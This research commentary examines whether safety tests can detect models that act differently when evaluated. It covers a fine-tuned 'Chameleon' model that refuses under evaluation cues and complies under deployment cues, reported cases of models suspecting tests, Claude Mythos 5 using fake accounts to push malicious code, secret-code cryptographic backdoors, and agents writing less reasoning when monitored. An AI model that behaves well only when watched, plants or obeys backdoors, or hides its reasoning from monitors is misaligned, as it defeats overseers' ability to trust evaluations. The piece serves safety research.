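To show that such policies exist in modern language models, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into what the paper calls a Chameleon model. Each prompt from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF appeared with two system prompts, one announcing an evaluation and the other announcing deployment. The model learned to print a "refuse" label in the first case and a "comply" label in the second, without ever having to produce harmful text. Training took about 1,500 examples and a single graphics processor.

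With the original system prompts, the model printed the intended label on 100% of new prompts in both settings. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the system prompts while keeping their meaning.

| Reworded system prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1,440 cases) | 458 | 0 | 982 | 31.8% |
| Deployment (1,440 cases) | 501 | 1 | 938 | 0.07% |

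Over both settings, the model printed the intended label in 15.9% of cases. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from the original 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 0.84, which the paper defines as the loss of compliance when signs of evaluation become implicit. By that definition, only the reworded evaluation prompts should count, and the gap is 0.68. The paper also states that the model selected a different policy in about 84% of cases. But on the reworded evaluation prompts it never chose "comply", and all its errors were responses without either label.

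The demonstration shows that one set of weights can contain two policies and that a cue in the prompt can select between them, but not that the model recognises tests. When the prompt was reworded, the model printed "refuse" slightly more often if the prompt meant deployment than if it meant evaluation, so it had apparently learned to react to particular wording. Its outputs also named the current mode before the label, which would have alerted any tester who read them.

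### What training can rule out

One objection is that training favours simple policies, and "behave well" is simpler than "behave well if this looks like a test". Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning produced the conditional policy easily, so we can't rely on a preference for simplicity to exclude it. This reply is only partly convincing, because the experiment shows that a model can readily learn the conditional policy, but not that it would do so without being taught. Every example in the demonstration rewarded the conditional policy, whereas a developer who wants a safe model would not reward harmful responses outside tests.

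A developer who knows how a model was trained can judge some policies very unlikely without testing for them. For example, a model might in principle become harmful whenever a prompt mentions a certain village, but the developer has good reason to doubt that it does if nothing in its training connected the village with harm.

The possibility that a model's behaviour depends on signs of a test is harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning rewards responses in environments that developers have built and graders can inspect, so the model gets direct practice at behaving well there. Its behaviour elsewhere depends on how that practice generalises. Pretraining text also describes AI evaluations, so a model can learn what they look like. These facts make the second premise plausible, but experiments are needed to show how often a model's behaviour changes.

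### How often models suspect a test

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered this possibility in 96% of runs. This figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the news report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

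Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested affects how confident the company is that the model is safe, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. One measure that cheema discusses comes closer to measuring whether the model acts on it. Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached this score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size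 of the effect, so the choice could be a more careful answer, a more reckless one, or something with no bearing on safety.

Experiments that change what a model believes about a test are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt for a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, but it is the kind of difference the theorem requires.

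Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, and a correct objective had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps between test and use.

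The two studies may be compatible, because the line peralice added mentioned both a test and what it was testing. Together they suggest that what a model infers a test is measuring can affect its behaviour more than whether it detects a test at all. They also show that a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming every model behaves somewhat worse in use than in the test.

Trying to measure whether a model knows it is being tested can make it aware of the test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers often ask models directly whether a prompt looks like a test, and that the question itself signals a test. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, so the share of transcripts that mention a test may underestimate how often models recognise one.

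### When one result has two explanations

In July 2026, while AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to get a real developer to accept malicious code and used fake accounts to add pressure. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere.

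Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

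This seems right, because a model can also mistake real life for a test. A model that attacks only when it believes nobody real is involved would spare real people only if it never made that mistake. If it attacks half the time when it believes this, and wrongly believes it in 2% of real situations, it would attack real people in 1% of real situations.

### Tests that look exactly like use

If the model could not tell tests from use, would the argument fail? Santos-Grueiro gives a bound that helps to answer this. Let V be the total variation distance between a model's actions in tests and in use, and let I be the mutual information between everything the model observes and which of the two settings it is in. If the settings are equally likely, then

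V ≤ √(2I),

with I in nats. If the observations reveal nothing about the setting, I is zero and the model must behave the same way in both.

The bound shows how realistic a test has to be. Suppose the test and real use differ only in a single sign, which identifies the setting correctly 57% of the time in both. The sign carries only about 0.01 nats of information, but the bound allows the probability of harm to differ by 0.14. A model that caused harm exactly when the sign indicated real use would reach this difference, giving harmful responses 43% of the time in the test and 57% in use. A model could be harmful in use but never in the test only if it had a sign of real use that never appeared in the test. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a million, the sign could be right no more than 50.00005% of the time. A test that looks realistic to people, or even to another model, may fall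 far short of this. Most models won't exploit every sign, so testers should usually expect a smaller difference than the bound allows.

Replaying real conversations makes the test prompts more like those in use, but earlier results on agents showed that this only partly solves the problem. Testers also cannot obtain some inputs in advance. If a policy changes its behaviour when given credible news from 2028, a tester in 2026 will see no sign of this unless they can forge such news convincingly.

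Even a perfectly realistic test would leave the first premise in place. It would restore the ordinary guarantees of random sampling, which cover common failures but not very rare ones. The most realistic test is monitored deployment, but any harm it reveals has already happened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment, and explains where each falls short.

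### Behaviour or goals

Santos-Grueiro calls the property that tests fail to identify "latent alignment". This could mean the model's full response distribution, including responses to prompts outside the test, or the goals behind that distribution. The theorem concerns the response distribution, because its two policies respond differently to some prompts. Even complete knowledge of that distribution would not settle whether alignment also depends on goals.

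Two models can respond identically to every input but change differently under further training. In a toy example, the log-odds of refusing a certain harmful request are the product of two weights. The weights are 2 and 2 in the first model, and 40 and 0.1 in the second. Both products are 4, so both models comply 1.8% of the time. If the models also match on every other input, no prompt can distinguish them.

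A developer then trains each model on one example of compliance, taking a single gradient step of size 0.001. The change in each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the second model's small weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.06. Its compliance rate rises to 8.1%, while the first model's stays at about 1.8%.

One view is that the two original models are equally aligned. A model affects people through its outputs, and these models have the same outputs in every possible situation. If one planned to betray its users under certain conditions, its response distribution for those conditions would already include the betrayal, and so would the other model's. Further training produces a new model, which developers should assess separately.

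The opposing view is that alignment should tell us something about how a model will behave after further training. Developers rarely leave a model unchanged, and customers often fine-tune it on their own data. One model might refuse harmful requests because it cares about the victims, and another because refusing happens to serve some different aim. Further training might then preserve the first model's refusals and remove the second's. A definition that does not distinguish the two models would omit the difference that matters most to whoever trains them next.

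The toy example supports part of each view. It proves that the response distribution can leave out something important. But two weights have no goals, so a different reaction to training is not evidence of a different goal. For a model with fixed weights, the response distribution contains everything that could affect a user. To cover later versions, a developer can extend the definition to include the responses after each of a specified set of training procedures. The extended definition is still behavioural, but even harder to test. Goals might still be the best explanation of a model's behaviour, and a good explanation would help to predict untested behaviour.

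### Differences no efficient tester can find

Even if a model never changes, testers may be unable to check its full response distribution, because an untrusted developer can use cryptography to hide harmful behaviour. Suppose the developer modifies a safe model so that it obeys any request accompanied by a secret 256-bit code. The developer can trigger the harmful behaviour at will, but a random guess at the code succeeds only about once in 10^77 attempts, so a tester who only sends prompts has no realistic chance of finding it.

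Access to the weights may not be enough either. The model could contain only a hash of the code, which is easy to compute from the code but infeasible to reverse. A tester might then discover that the model checks for something but not learn what it is. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, cryptographers have proved that for some simple kinds of model, no efficient tester can even detect that such a backdoor exists, even with all the weights.

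These constructions need someone to plant the difference deliberately, so they aren't evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable failures. Their effect depends on the definition of alignment. The modified model meets a limit on average harm in ordinary use if the safe model does, because the two behave alike without the code. But it violates any definition that requires good behaviour on every possible prompt, and no efficient test can reveal the violation. The same is true of a limit on max-divergence from the safe model for every prompt.

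### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro suggests recording a model's internal activations along with its responses. The activations could distinguish many policies that give the same responses, including A and B if they compute their answers differently during a test. For example, a tester might find that a model represents the test format internally and that this representation affects whether it refuses.

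Taylor, a researcher at AISI writing in a personal capacity, reports that testers can usually find hidden goals that developers have planted, if the model is aware of them, by using internal methods or writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. But Taylor warns that current oversight may be on "easy-mode" compared with what more capable models will require. Planted goals also let testers check their methods against a known answer. Finding one doesn't show that the same methods would find a goal that nobody planted, or that a model is safe if they detect no hidden goal.

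The reasoning that models write before they answer is the easiest internal evidence to read, but it is becoming less informative. In tests that AISI describes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most. OpenAI has also found that its agents write much less reasoning when told that a monitor is present. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

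Recording activations on test prompts is still a finite test, so two models could match on every recorded activation and differ on other prompts. The weights determine the response to every prompt, so a proof about all prompts is possible in principle, but nobody has a practical way to produce one for a large language model. Santos-Grueiro also notes that showing an internal feature reflects robust alignment, rather than a superficial rule that happens to work in tests, remains an open problem. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 illustrates a more immediate gap. Anthropic's tools could connect the model's awareness of a test to a choice, but a developer can't tell from that connection what the model would have chosen without the awareness.
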